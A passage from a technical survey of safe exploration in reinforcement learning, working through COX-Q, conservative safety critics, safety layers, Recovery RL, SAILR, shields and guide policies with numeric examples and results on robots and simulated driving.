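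If the predicted cost of the target policy's action is within the limit, the behaviour policy shifts towards higher optimistic reward and ignores cost. (The paper's pseudo-code also subtracts a cost term here, so an implementer has to choose between the two versions.) If the predicted cost is above the limit, the starting point is

g_r − λg_c,

where g_r and g_c are the slopes of optimistic reward and optimistic cost. This direction can still make things worse, because a strong pull from reward can outweigh the cost term.

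Suppose the warehouse cart's action has two parts, speed and steering, with equal spread. Each extra unit of speed adds 3 to predicted reward and 2 to predicted cost. Steering does not affect reward, but each unit of steering towards a nearby person adds 1 to cost. The slopes are then g_r = (3, 0) and g_c = (2, 1). With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is

(3, 0) − 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2, −0.5).

The cart would speed up a lot and steer away a little. The cost is already over the limit, and this would raise it by 2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 per unit of movement.

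Li and colleagues call this a gradient conflict. COX-Q replaces the direction with the nearest one along which predicted reward does not fall and predicted cost does not rise. Here, that means removing the component along g_c, which leaves (0.6, −1.2). The cart now speeds up slightly and steers firmly away. Predicted cost does not change, since 2 × 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and predicted reward still rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

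The correction also keeps exploration from becoming so cautious that the agent never learns the task. With λ = 5, the combined direction is (−7, −5), which sacrifices reward by slowing the cart sharply. COX-Q changes it to (0, −5), so the cart steers away at the same speed. The exploratory shift therefore never slows this cart, even when slowing would reduce cost fastest, and the target policy itself has to learn to slow down.

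### How far to step

Once COX-Q has a direction, it looks for the longest step that keeps the average of the critics' cost predictions within the limit. Let Q_c be the predicted cost at the target policy's mean action, m the rise in predicted cost per unit of step, and η the longest step that δ allows. The rule is:

- If m is negative, take the full step η, because predicted cost falls along the way.
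- If m is positive and Q_c is within the limit d, take the smaller of η and (d − Q_c) / m.
- Otherwise, take no step, so the behaviour policy is the same as the target policy.

Suppose the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8, cost rises by 4 per unit of step and the maximum step is 1. The remaining budget is 2, so the longest step COX-Q can take is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the predicted cost were 5, the budget would allow a step of 1.25, and COX-Q would stop at the maximum of 1. If the predicted cost were 11, COX-Q would take no step in a direction that raised cost further. ORAC would take its full step whatever budget was left.

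An agent can stay within the budget at every step and still exceed it over a whole episode, because the calculation assumes the agent will follow the target policy after the current step, when it will actually explore again. In the example, the shift adds 2 units of expected cost. If the next state also has a predicted cost of 8, the agent can add another 2 there, and five such steps would add about 10 to the expected total before discounting.

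Above the limit, the rule can also switch abruptly between a full step and no step. In the cart example, the corrected direction keeps optimistic cost constant, but the step rule uses the average prediction, which has a slightly different slope. If that slope is (1.9, 1), predicted cost falls by 0.06 per unit and the cart takes the full step, but if it is (2.1, 1), predicted cost rises by 0.06 per unit and the cart takes no step. Li and colleagues note a similar problem near the best action, where the direction keeps reversing and the full-length steps amount to extra random noise.

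For this reason, COX-Q also adjusts δ using measured cost. When recent steps in the replay buffer have cost more than the limit allows, δ should fall, which shortens the maximum step. When they have cost less, δ should rise again, up to a fixed ceiling. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but Li and colleagues' account of their driving tests makes the intention clear.) This feedback does not depend on the cost critic, so it can catch both critic errors and the accumulation of small steps. However, it reacts only after the cost has occurred, and it can remove only the cost that exploration adds. At δ = 0 the agent follows the target policy, which may itself exceed the limit.

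### Tests on robot speed and navigation

Li and colleagues first trained four different legged robots to run under a speed limit, with ten training runs per method. The paper's main text gives the cost limit as 5 per episode, but its appendix gives 25. COX-Q's training cost stayed close to the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. They learned little about safety from the Humanoid robot, because it never learned to walk fast enough to break the speed limit with any of the competing methods.

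They then compared full COX-Q with two variants that kept its quantile critics, one without optimistic exploration and one with ORAC-style exploration. Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised training cost, but only COX-Q's kept it within the limit. All three versions achieved higher returns than the competing methods, so Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the critics. An operator who cares mainly about training cost might reasonably leave out optimistic exploration on tasks like these.

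The navigation experiments used Point and Car robots on five Goal, Button and Push tasks, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. COX-Q matched or exceeded the returns of the other off-policy methods, and its lead was clearest on the two Car Button tasks and the Push task. Its training and test costs exceeded the limit earlier in training but ended below it.

Controlling exploration made little difference here, as the three versions performed about equally well. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely the reward and cost gradients conflicted. During the first 200,000 steps, they conflicted less than 10 per cent of the time, and on the Push task less than 2 per cent. Obstacles are sparse, so a robot in open space can usually make progress without raising its predicted cost. Most gradients are also close to zero when rewards and costs are rare, which makes the direction of exploration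 nearly random whichever rule the designer picks.

The cost critic underestimated cost early in training, when the violations occurred. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is this underestimation rather than the way the agent explores.

### Simulated driving

Conflicts were much more common in the driving tests. In the SMARTS simulator, a car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or T-junction without lights. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 0.01 per episode. A collision costs 10, so this limit allows about one collision in 1,000 episodes, far fewer than any learner has at first. The car therefore spent its training above the limit, where COX-Q checks for conflicts.

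With such a strict limit, the feedback from measured cost would have driven δ to zero, so Li and colleagues disabled that feedback. Partial steps were also unavailable, because above the limit the rule allows only a full step or none. The driving results therefore test COX-Q's choice of direction and its ability to reject a step, but not its ability to use a budget gradually.

The table covers one training run of 512,000 steps per method and scenario, followed by 2,000 test runs. Unsafe training events are collisions and road departures after the first 5,120 steps. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. CPPO-PID is an on-policy method with a PID-controlled multiplier, and ORAC here uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

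| Method | Overtaking: unsafe training events / test collisions / timeouts | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 3,697 / 331 / 0 | 4,969 / 183 / 0 | 5,513 / 195 / 0 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,570 / 194 / 2 | 1,755 / 33 / 0 | 1,965 / 55 / 0 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 186 / 1 | 739 / 23 / 1 | 1,675 / 36 / 17 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 97 / 887 | 3,589 / 18 / 12 | 3,837 / 28 / 86 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 / 0 | 1,123 / 12 / 0 | 1,794 / 21 / 5 |

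The comparison with ORAC is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in how they explore. COX-Q had 57 per cent fewer unsafe events in training across the three scenarios, with a large gap in each. The two methods had similar numbers of test collisions, 132 and 143 in total, a difference that could easily be chance. But ORAC's car timed out in 887 of 2,000 overtaking tests, while COX-Q's never did. That fits the idea that the direction rule prevents excessive caution, although another training run might have produced a very different number of timeouts.

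CAL, which does not use optimistic exploration, was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios. At the intersection, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events and CAL had 739. But COX-Q had fewer collisions in testing, with 12 against CAL's 23 at the intersection and about half as many as CAL in the overtaking tests. With one training run per method, it is hard to tell how much of this advantage would recur in new runs, or how much comes from exploration rather than from COX-Q's different critics.

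None of these methods is close to safe enough for learning on a road. The car makes a decision every quarter of a second, so 512,000 steps amount to about 36 hours of driving, and COX-Q's 1,123 unsafe events at the intersection happened about once every two minutes. Even after training, its policy exceeded the average cost limit of 0.01. It had 12 collisions and two road departures in 2,000 tests, for an average cost of 0.07, and no other method did better in any scenario.

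### When the predicted budget is wrong

COX-Q's step rule depends on accurate cost predictions. Suppose the limit is 10 and the true future cost is 15, but the critic predicts a cost of 0.1 that rises by 0.1 per unit of step. The rule then calculates that a step of (10 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 99 is within the limit, so it allows the maximum step. The danger is greatest early in training, when the critic has little data.

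Measured cost can reveal the error, but as with SL-SAC, raising the penalty does not help while the predicted cost is the same for every action. In a two-action example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the penalty multiplier grows forever while the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. Similarly, COX-Q's feedback would reduce δ to zero, but the agent would keep acting with an unsafe target policy.

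Li and colleagues suggest making better use of the few costly steps in the buffer through prioritised experience replay, which draws records with large prediction errors more often. A designer can also make the cost signal less sparse. In their driving work, Li and colleagues tried a cost that rises before any impact, based on the time to collision. Compared with a plain cost for unsafe events, this sped up learning at first but led to a worse final policy, possibly because measures like time to collision capture only some kinds of danger.

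*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes a way to spread the recorded cost over the steps that led up to it. For example, a cost of 1 at the end of a ten-step approach to a crash could become 0.1 on each step. If the total cost stays the same, the same policies meet the limit and the best of them remains the best, but the critic receives a signal at every step. The method learns from a fixed set of records, so it could help train a cost critic before exploration starts, but it has not been shown to work on data that changes as an agent explores.

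Correcting the critic's average error, as Liu and colleagues do in SGPC, is simpler but less powerful. In the worked step, if the critic's prediction of 8 were 3 too low, a similar correction would raise it to 11 and COX-Q would take no step. But the correction would not change the slope, so it could not improve the direction of exploration.

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team, suggests that better estimates can replace some exploration. Cautious methods lower the reward estimate and raise the cost estimate separately. Suppose one critic predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 for an action, and another predicts 14 and 8. Taking the worst of each gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, a combination that neither critic predicts. COP-Q keeps the cautious cost estimate but lowers the reward estimate by less when the critics that predict higher cost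 also predict higher reward.

COP-Q does not use optimistic exploration, yet its returns were comparable to ORAC's on three of four level 2 navigation tasks, and its cost settled near or below the limit. CAL was so conservative on these tasks that its cost was almost zero and its return was much lower. These results support the view that the critics limited the earlier methods in navigation more than the behaviour policy did.

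Sparse costs remain a weakness of COP-Q. When a simulated humanoid's safety signal combined staying upright with forward speed, the robot trained with COP-Q fell in an average of 31 of 1,000 test episodes, compared with more than 900 for each of three simpler ways of combining the critics. When the signal recorded only whether the robot was upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training became unstable on Humanoid and Hopper. The critics' safety predictions were then too similar for the method to estimate reliably how they varied with reward. If a known safe policy is available, an agent can instead use the approach in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which tries risky behaviour in a learned model and switches to the safe policy on the real system when the budget requires it.

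## Checking actions before they are carried out

COX-Q can shorten or cancel an exploratory shift, but the agent still carries out whatever action the target policy chooses. A separate check can catch dangerous actions from both the target policy and the exploration policy. The check estimates the danger of each proposed action, and the agent carries out the action if the estimate is low enough. Otherwise, the check draws another action from the policy, alters the proposed one or hands control to a backup policy. A check can stop a single bad action, whereas a Lagrange multiplier changes the policy only over many updates. But if the danger estimates are learned, they are based on little data early in training, as a cost critic's are.

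### Conservative safety critics

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues train a critic to predict the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. The only safety signal is 1 when a failure occurs, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

To counter underestimation bias, they train the critic to predict too much danger. Its loss is

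½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y)² + α × (average Q of stored actions − average Q of the current policy's actions),

where y is the usual one-step target and both averages in the second term cover the same buffer states. Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions the policy would take now and lowers them for actions already in the buffer. If the critic could fit every action separately, the loss would be lowest at

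Q(s, a) = y + α(π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1),

where b is the share of each action in the buffer. Suppose an action makes up 20 per cent of the stored actions in some state. With the published α of 0.5, its estimate rises by 0.25 if the current policy takes it 30 per cent of the time, and falls by 0.25 if the policy takes it 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the adjustment is never negative.

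This margin remains even when the critic predicts zero danger everywhere, whereas the disagreement between critics in CAL disappears. But before the first failure, the margin reflects only how the policy has changed, so it cannot distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

### The threshold and the redraws

The agent carries out an action only if its predicted failure probability is at most

(1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate),

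where both rates are per episode. With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 0.10 and a recent rate of 0.05, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The idea is to spread the unused allowance of 0.05 over about 100 steps, the effective horizon at this discount factor.

This is very strict because the threshold is an allowance for one step, while the critic predicts failure over the rest of the episode. Suppose 5 per cent of episodes fail, always 100 steps after the start. An accurate critic would predict 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018 for a typical first action, which is 37 times the threshold. If the recent failure rate rises above the allowed rate, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass. The threshold also starts at zero because the algorithm initially sets the recent rate equal to the allowed rate.

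When an action fails the check, the agent draws another from the same policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk, even though that risk is above the threshold. Without this rule, a critic that overestimates danger everywhere would stop the agent from acting. In the implementation Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the agent also picks the lowest-risk action when several pass, so if it always makes all 100 draws, the threshold has no effect on its choice.

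Redrawing an action from the policy can help only if the policy sometimes produces a safer one. If a car's policy has learned to accelerate towards a junction, 100 draws may not include hard braking.

### What the failure bound guarantees

The critic learns off-policy, from a buffer that can include data from earlier policies or other sources. But the published policy update is close to TRPO. It uses data from the latest policy and limits the KL divergence between successive policies to δ = 0.01. It also uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the policy's predicted failure rate within the allowed limit.

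Small updates are necessary for the method's main theoretical result. With high probability, the failure probability of the new policy is at most

allowed rate + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)².

Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage, which is the extra failure probability from taking an action instead of following the old policy. A is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the last term is

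0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

This is far above 1, so the bound is uninformative. Overestimation would cancel the term only if Δ were about 1.4. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's estimates at 1, so with A = 0.1, Δ cannot exceed 1.1.

To reduce the last term to 0.05 without help from overestimation, δ would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, nearly eight million times smaller than the published setting. The term would also be 0.05 at the published δ if A were about 0.000036, meaning an update barely changed the risk in any state. Lowering γ to 0.9 leaves the term at 1.27. Lowering γ to 0.5 brings the term to 0.03, but the critic then gives little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead.

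Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if the allowed failure rate shrinks over time. That proof assumes overestimation cancels the same term, so it has the same problem at these settings. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results on five robot tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with four training runs per task. They compared it with CPO, TRPO without a constraint, TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a check that used 20 ordinary critics. Across the tasks, their method had failure rates up to 50 per cent lower than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better rewards.

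In the first two tasks, a Point or Car robot had to cross a maze with traps and failed if it spent 25 steps in the traps. On the Car task, adding 1,000 records labelled safe or unsafe to the buffer before training reduced failures further. The other methods also improved, but less.

In two tasks, a robot arm pushed a block across a table. The arm failed one task if the upright block toppled and the other if the block left a marked area. In the fifth task, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. All the methods started that task with a controller that could already keep the robot standing still, so the result does not show how often a robot would fall while learning to stand.

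The conservative critic brought failures close to zero much earlier than CPO and the 20-critic check did. Lowering the allowed failure rate reduced failures in every task but slowed the growth of reward. Failures still occurred when the allowed rate was zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was inaccurate. At the other settings, the failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each.

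### The smallest correction

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calculates a safe alternative directly instead of redrawing actions from the policy. It adds a safety layer as a final step after the policy network, which changes an action by the smallest amount needed to meet the limit.

The layer uses a model of a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that has to stay below a limit. The model predicts that

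next value = current value + g(s) · a,

where a neural network calculates the sensitivities g from the state. The prediction is linear in the action, so finding the nearest safe action takes only simple arithmetic:

corrected action = a − g × max(0, predicted value − limit) / (g · g).

Suppose a server room is at 25 °C and has a limit of 27 °C. Each unit of computing load raises the temperature by 2 °C on the first rack and by 1 °C on the second, so g = (2, 1). The policy proposes one unit on each, which would bring the room to 28 °C. The excess is 1 °C and g · g = 2² + 1² = 5, so the layer subtracts (1/5)g from the proposed loads, which is 0.4 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The predicted temperature is then 25 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 27 °C.

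The formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. In a corner, moving away from one wall can bring a robot too close to the other. Dalal and colleagues found no problem with corners in their tests. Where limits overlap, they suggest modelling the distance to the nearest wall as a single quantity.

They tested the layer with DDPG on four simulated tasks: keeping a ball near a moving target in one or three dimensions, and steering a spaceship to a target along a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena. They trained ten policies per task and ran an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, none of these evaluation episodes had a violation. DDPG without the layer had many violations, even with a penalty for approaching the walls, and never learned the spaceship tasks.

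The count of zero violations doesn't cover the collection of data to train the safety model. Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the object crossed a boundary. They suggest that on real equipment, the boundary could be a conservative limit at which an existing controller takes over. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode instead of changing it at every step, the model fit the data better but the safety layer performed worse.

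The model predicts only one step ahead, so the layer needs a margin large enough for the system to stop. The spaceship's margin was 5 per cent of the corridor's width. The car in the earlier braking example would need a margin of at least 25 m, or the layer might intervene too late to prevent a crash.

Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from updating the model during training. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a library for safe driving research, does update it, because a changing policy takes the car into states unlike those in the original data.

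### Switching to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains two policies and a critic that estimates future safety violations. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward. The recovery policy is trained to minimise the critic's estimate, and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is above a threshold. Separating the policies avoids having to balance reward and safety in one objective.

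The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a violation is certain in k steps, an accurate critic outputs γᵏ. With a safety discount factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the estimate first exceeds the threshold five steps before the violation (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A car that takes 25 steps to stop would need a discount factor of at least 0.953 with the same threshold. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount factor spreads the estimate over so many states that the critic no longer distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

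Recovery RL trained its critic and recovery policy on recorded violations before the task began, and continued to update both during training. The task policy used SAC. Performance in six simulated tasks was measured by adding 1 to the numbers of successes and violations, then dividing the first by the second. The resulting ratios were 2 to 20 times as high as those of the next best method. This measure can favour an agent that does little. For example, 10 successes with no violations score 11, while 100 successes with 9 violations score 10.1. But in the reported results, the method also usually had fewer violations at a similar success rate.

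The method was also tested on a physical surgical robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, its ratio was three times that of the next best method.

In most of the simulated tasks, most violations occurred when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it. On two tasks in which an arm had to lift a block without toppling others, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn.

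### Comparing an action with the backup

A fixed threshold can trigger an intervention that does not help. If every available action is dangerous, replacing the proposed one may not reduce the risk. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, intervenes only if

risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup's action > η.

Both risks are calculated assuming that the backup policy is in control afterwards, and their difference is an estimate of the cost advantage. The table compares this rule at η = 0.05 with a fixed threshold of 0.10.

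| Backup's risk | Proposed action's risk | Fixed threshold | SAILR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | accept | intervene |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | intervene | accept |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | intervene | intervene |

In the first row, the proposed action is eight times as risky as the backup's action, but both risks are below the threshold. In the second row, intervening would interrupt learning and reduce risk only slightly.

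Small differences can still add up over an episode. Wagener and colleagues prove that the checked agent's probability of failure exceeds the estimated risk of using the backup throughout by at most (σ + η) / (1 − γ), where σ measures how far the risk estimates fall short of a consistency condition. If the estimates are exact and η = 0, the checked agent is at least as safe as the backup.

The bound is sensitive to estimation error. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in otherwise exact estimates can raise σ to 0.002, which raises the bound by 0.2. Wagener and colleagues used η = 0.2 for the HalfCheetah robot, which adds 20 to the bound and makes it as uninformative as the one for conservative safety critics. On a simpler point robot, they used η = 0 when they calculated risk with a model of the robot's movement.

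SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO, a Lagrangian method and a version of that method with a conservative safety critic. When the model used for the check assumed half the point robot's true mass, SAILR still worked well with a cost that rose gradually near the boundary, but violations kept accumulating with a cost only for crossing it. Wagener and colleagues used PPO, so the results do not show how well SAILR works with a replay buffer.

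### Shields and control barrier functions

Some checks derive safe actions from a model of the system, so they do not have to learn from failures. A shield blocks actions that could break a formal rule, such as "never enter the junction while another vehicle is in it". A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A common form of this check requires h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next state and κ is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall and κ is 0.1, a robot 1 m away may move at most 10 cm closer in the next step.

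In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) note that shields based on temporal logic suit only discrete states and actions, and that barrier functions are hard to find for complex systems. For a small power grid with batteries, they instead calculate the set of safe charge levels by working backwards from a possible emergency.

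Suppose the grid must be able to run for three hours without outside power, and its consumers need 2 kWh more per hour than local generators produce. The battery may be empty at the end of the outage, so it must hold at least 2 kWh one hour before the end, 4 kWh two hours before and 6 kWh at the start. If it holds 7 kWh and the agent proposes selling 3 kWh, the check reduces the sale to 1 kWh. Eichelbeck and colleagues' version also accounts for charging losses and uses cautious forecasts.

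The model can be much simpler than the real grid as long as it includes everything the grid might do, because it gives no protection against failures it omits.

### Checking against the budget already spent

A recent learned check takes account of earlier costs in the same episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* lets the agent carry out a proposed action only if

discounted cost so far + γᵗ × cautious estimate of future cost < d.

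The future cost is the estimated cost if a known safe policy takes over after the proposed action. Suppose the limit d is 2.5, the cost so far is 1.2 and the agent is at step 50, where γᵗ is about 0.605. If the estimated future cost is 2.0, the total is 1.2 + 0.605 × 2.0 = 2.41, so the agent may proceed. If the estimate is 2.3, the total is 2.59, so the safe policy takes over.

The paper proves that, with high probability, every training episode meets the cost limit. The proof requires, among other things, a learned model with reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. The safety margin for this uncertainty includes a factor of γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so even slight uncertainty about the next step can trigger a switch.

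This running budget is more flexible than allowing equal risk at each step, as the Gaussian process shielding method does, because an agent that has been safe so far can take more risk later.

### What to store when the check changes an action

A check creates a problem for the replay buffer, because the proposed action and the executed one can differ. Suppose the warehouse cart proposes driving past a person at 2 m/s, but the check reduces the speed to 1 m/s. The cart passes safely and earns a reward of 0.5. The algorithm could store either speed with this outcome:

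| Stored action | What the record describes | Risk if the algorithm stores nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (executed) | how the cart responds to 1 m/s | the actor never learns what happens when it proposes 2 m/s |
| 2 m/s (proposed) | what happens when the cart proposes 2 m/s with the check on | the cost critic learns that 2 m/s is safe |

If the cost critic trained on proposed actions paired with the outcomes of their safe replacements, it would learn to rate blocked actions as safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore keep two buffers. The safety critic and recovery policy learn from executed actions, while the task policy learns from proposed ones. When the task policy learned from executed actions instead, their agent rarely completed a block-lifting task, because the policy could not connect its proposals with their results.

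Off-policy learning can use the executed action just as it uses actions from earlier policies. An on-policy update cannot use it directly, because the current policy might almost never drive at 1 m/s in that situation. Redrawing causes a similar mismatch. Every candidate comes from the policy, but the least risky of 100 draws is not a typical one.

When the check intervenes, SAILR stores the proposed action with a penalty, as if the episode had ended there, and leaves the backup's steps out of the learner's record. This makes the data suitable for PPO. SAILR can still use those steps to improve the check's estimates.

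The critic's target also depends on whether the next action is checked. Suppose the future cost from the next state is 5 without the check and 0.5 with it. If the step itself has no cost and γ is 0.99, the target is 4.95 for the policy alone and about 0.5 for the checked agent. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the checked agent, so their critic can predict little danger for a task policy that would be unsafe on its own.

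### When a policy comes to depend on the check

Relabelling does little to train the task policy to act safely. The cart receives a reward of 0.5 whether it proposes 1 m/s or 2 m/s, because the check reduces both to the same speed. If the operator later removes the check, perhaps because it needs too much computing power, the cart may pass the person at 2 m/s.

Wagener and colleagues saw this kind of failure with the simulated robot HalfCheetah. A simple check predicted whether one part of the robot would leave its permitted height range on the next step. It prevented every violation in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the check. When they used a check that planned 16 steps ahead, the learned policy was safe even after the check was removed.

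They attribute the difference to states in which the simple check rejected every action. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for entering a passage, but the check then rejects every possible action and gives a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99, entering has a return of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while staying out has a return of 0. The agent therefore learns to enter, and without the check it goes on to fail. A penalty of 10 on the next step would prevent this, but if the penalty came 300 steps later, discounting would reduce it to 0.49 and entering would still have the higher return. SAILR's guarantee for the policy without the check therefore requires at least one acceptable action in every state.

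Eichelbeck and colleagues use a milder penalty, which grows with the size of the correction. If the cart lost 0.2 for every 1 m/s of correction, proposing 2 m/s would earn 0.3 and proposing 1 m/s would still earn 0.5. Conservative safety critics check the policy's actions and also train it under the cost limit, which discourages it from relying on the checks.

Penalties also discourage safe actions that the check rejects by mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and Wagener and colleagues' bound allows SAILR to lose up to 2 points of return for each percentage point of discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the check. On HalfCheetah, larger penalties made the policy safer when it ran without the check but reduced its return. A smaller penalty may be enough if the check will stay in place permanently. If the operator plans to remove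 the check, simulated tests with it switched off can show whether the policy depends on it before the real machine runs without it.

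## Safe starting points and guarantees during learning

When the agent takes its first step, its learned cost estimate isn't based on any data, so a cautious critic or a check on actions gives little protection. An agent without prior knowledge must sometimes fail, so safety from the start requires giving it some. That knowledge can come from past operation, a simulator, or a policy that people already trust. If the agent starts with a known safe policy, some methods have been proven to keep it within its cost limit throughout learning, but the proofs cover much simpler systems than robots.

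### Records of safe operation

Logs are available for many machines, and an off-policy method can train its critics on them before the agent acts. The data that helped conservative safety critics and Recovery RL included failures. If a log contains only safe operation, a cost critic can fit it perfectly by predicting zero cost for every action, including actions no operator tried.

If a log of 3,000 independent episodes contains no violations, the violation rate is at most about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but this bound applies only to policies that act like the one that produced the log. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, point out that methods for improving a policy from recorded data implicitly assume that the recorded policy explored enough. A careful operator explores very little,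 so a safe log is more useful as evidence that the operator's own policy is a safe fallback than as training data for a cost critic.

### A guide trained where violations are harmless

SaGui, the method in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, trains a fallback policy, called the guide, in a simulator or laboratory where violations do no harm. The guide learns with SAC-Lag before anyone has chosen the agent's real task. It earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, which encourages it to explore widely. A guide trained only to act as randomly as the cost limit allowed was also safe, but it explored a smaller area.

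On the real task, a second policy, the student, starts each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. This rule allows an unsafe step in any episode, so it suits a limit of 25 but not zero. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would choose. The Lagrange multiplier weights this bonus, so imitation counts most when the student's cost is too high.

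Because the guide produces some of the data, the algorithm weights each record by the student's probability of choosing the stored action divided by that of the behaviour policy, the policy that actually chose it. If the guide had a 40 per cent chance of choosing an action and the student had a 10 per cent chance, the record gets a quarter of the normal weight. The algorithm keeps these weights within fixed bounds.

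In three Safety Gym environments, with ten runs per method, only SaGui and EGPO of the seven methods stayed within the cost limit throughout training. EGPO had help from an expert policy already trained on the target task, and it still failed to learn a safe policy of its own. Starting SAC-Lag or CPO from a pretrained policy did not keep them safe, possibly because the pretraining used a different reward. A version of SaGui that phased the guide out on a fixed schedule was also unsafe. The comparison leaves out violations during the guide's own training, which is reasonable only if those violations were harmless.

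### A policy that only avoids failure

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues divide the work similarly for their cart and drone, which fail if the agent does nothing. Their safety policy ignores goals and learns only to return the system to a calm state and keep it there. It trains in simulation from varied starting states, for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone. The researchers reason that balancing works the same way everywhere, so the policy should also work in places it has never visited. A second policy then learns to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

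To decide when to switch, the algorithm estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to reach the calm region. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there, so if it arrives after T steps and stays, its return is γᵀ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a predicted return of 60.5 means T is about 50. The algorithm averages T over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes. In the main cart experiment, the safety policy takes over when this average exceeds 70 steps and gives back control when it falls below 30. The algorithm also switches if a second critic predicts that the system will come too close to failure.

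The worst cart run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps and the worst drone run had seven in a million, while some runs on each system had none. On the cart, the agent reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for a method that ignored safety, partly because some goals lay close to the ends of the track. Setting both thresholds to 30 prevented every failure, but the agent reached far fewer goals.

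Results depended heavily on the pretraining. One safety policy had no failures in three cart runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. With thresholds of 70 and 30, every cart failure happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, so a check on their disagreement, similar to CAL's upper bound, might have triggered the switch sooner.

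### When the simulator is wrong

SaGui comes with a proof that a guide meeting the cost limit in the simulator also meets it on the real system, under four conditions. The simulator and the real system must have the same actions, and the real system's limit must be at least as loose as the simulator's. The guide must be able to observe everything that affects future cost, and its future cost must be the same in both.

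The last condition is hard to meet because small differences add up. Suppose the real machine departs from the simulator on one step in 10,000, and the guide then acts unsafely for the rest of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, the expected extra cost is about 48, almost twice the usual limit of 25, even though more than 90 per cent of episodes contain no departure. Logs have a similar weakness if the machine has worn or its surroundings have changed since they were recorded.

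A model learned on the real system avoids this mismatch, but collecting its data requires running a policy on that system. A random policy, like the one Thomas and colleagues started with, can do harm immediately. A known safe policy, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoids this harm, but the model is then accurate only near the states that policy visits.

Neither SaGui nor the method of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues has been tested on a physical robot. Recovery RL has been tested on a physical surgical arm, and Ha and colleagues used SAC-Lag to teach a real walking robot, Minitaur, to move in three directions. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues note that Minitaur needed less human help as its policy improved, but that this approach does not explicitly enforce the constraint during exploration.

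### Staying near a trusted baseline

Some operators have a policy that works acceptably and want learning never to do much worse. Conservative exploration turns this into a condition on total reward. After every episode k, the agent must satisfy

J_r(π₁) + … + J_r(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × J_r(π_b),

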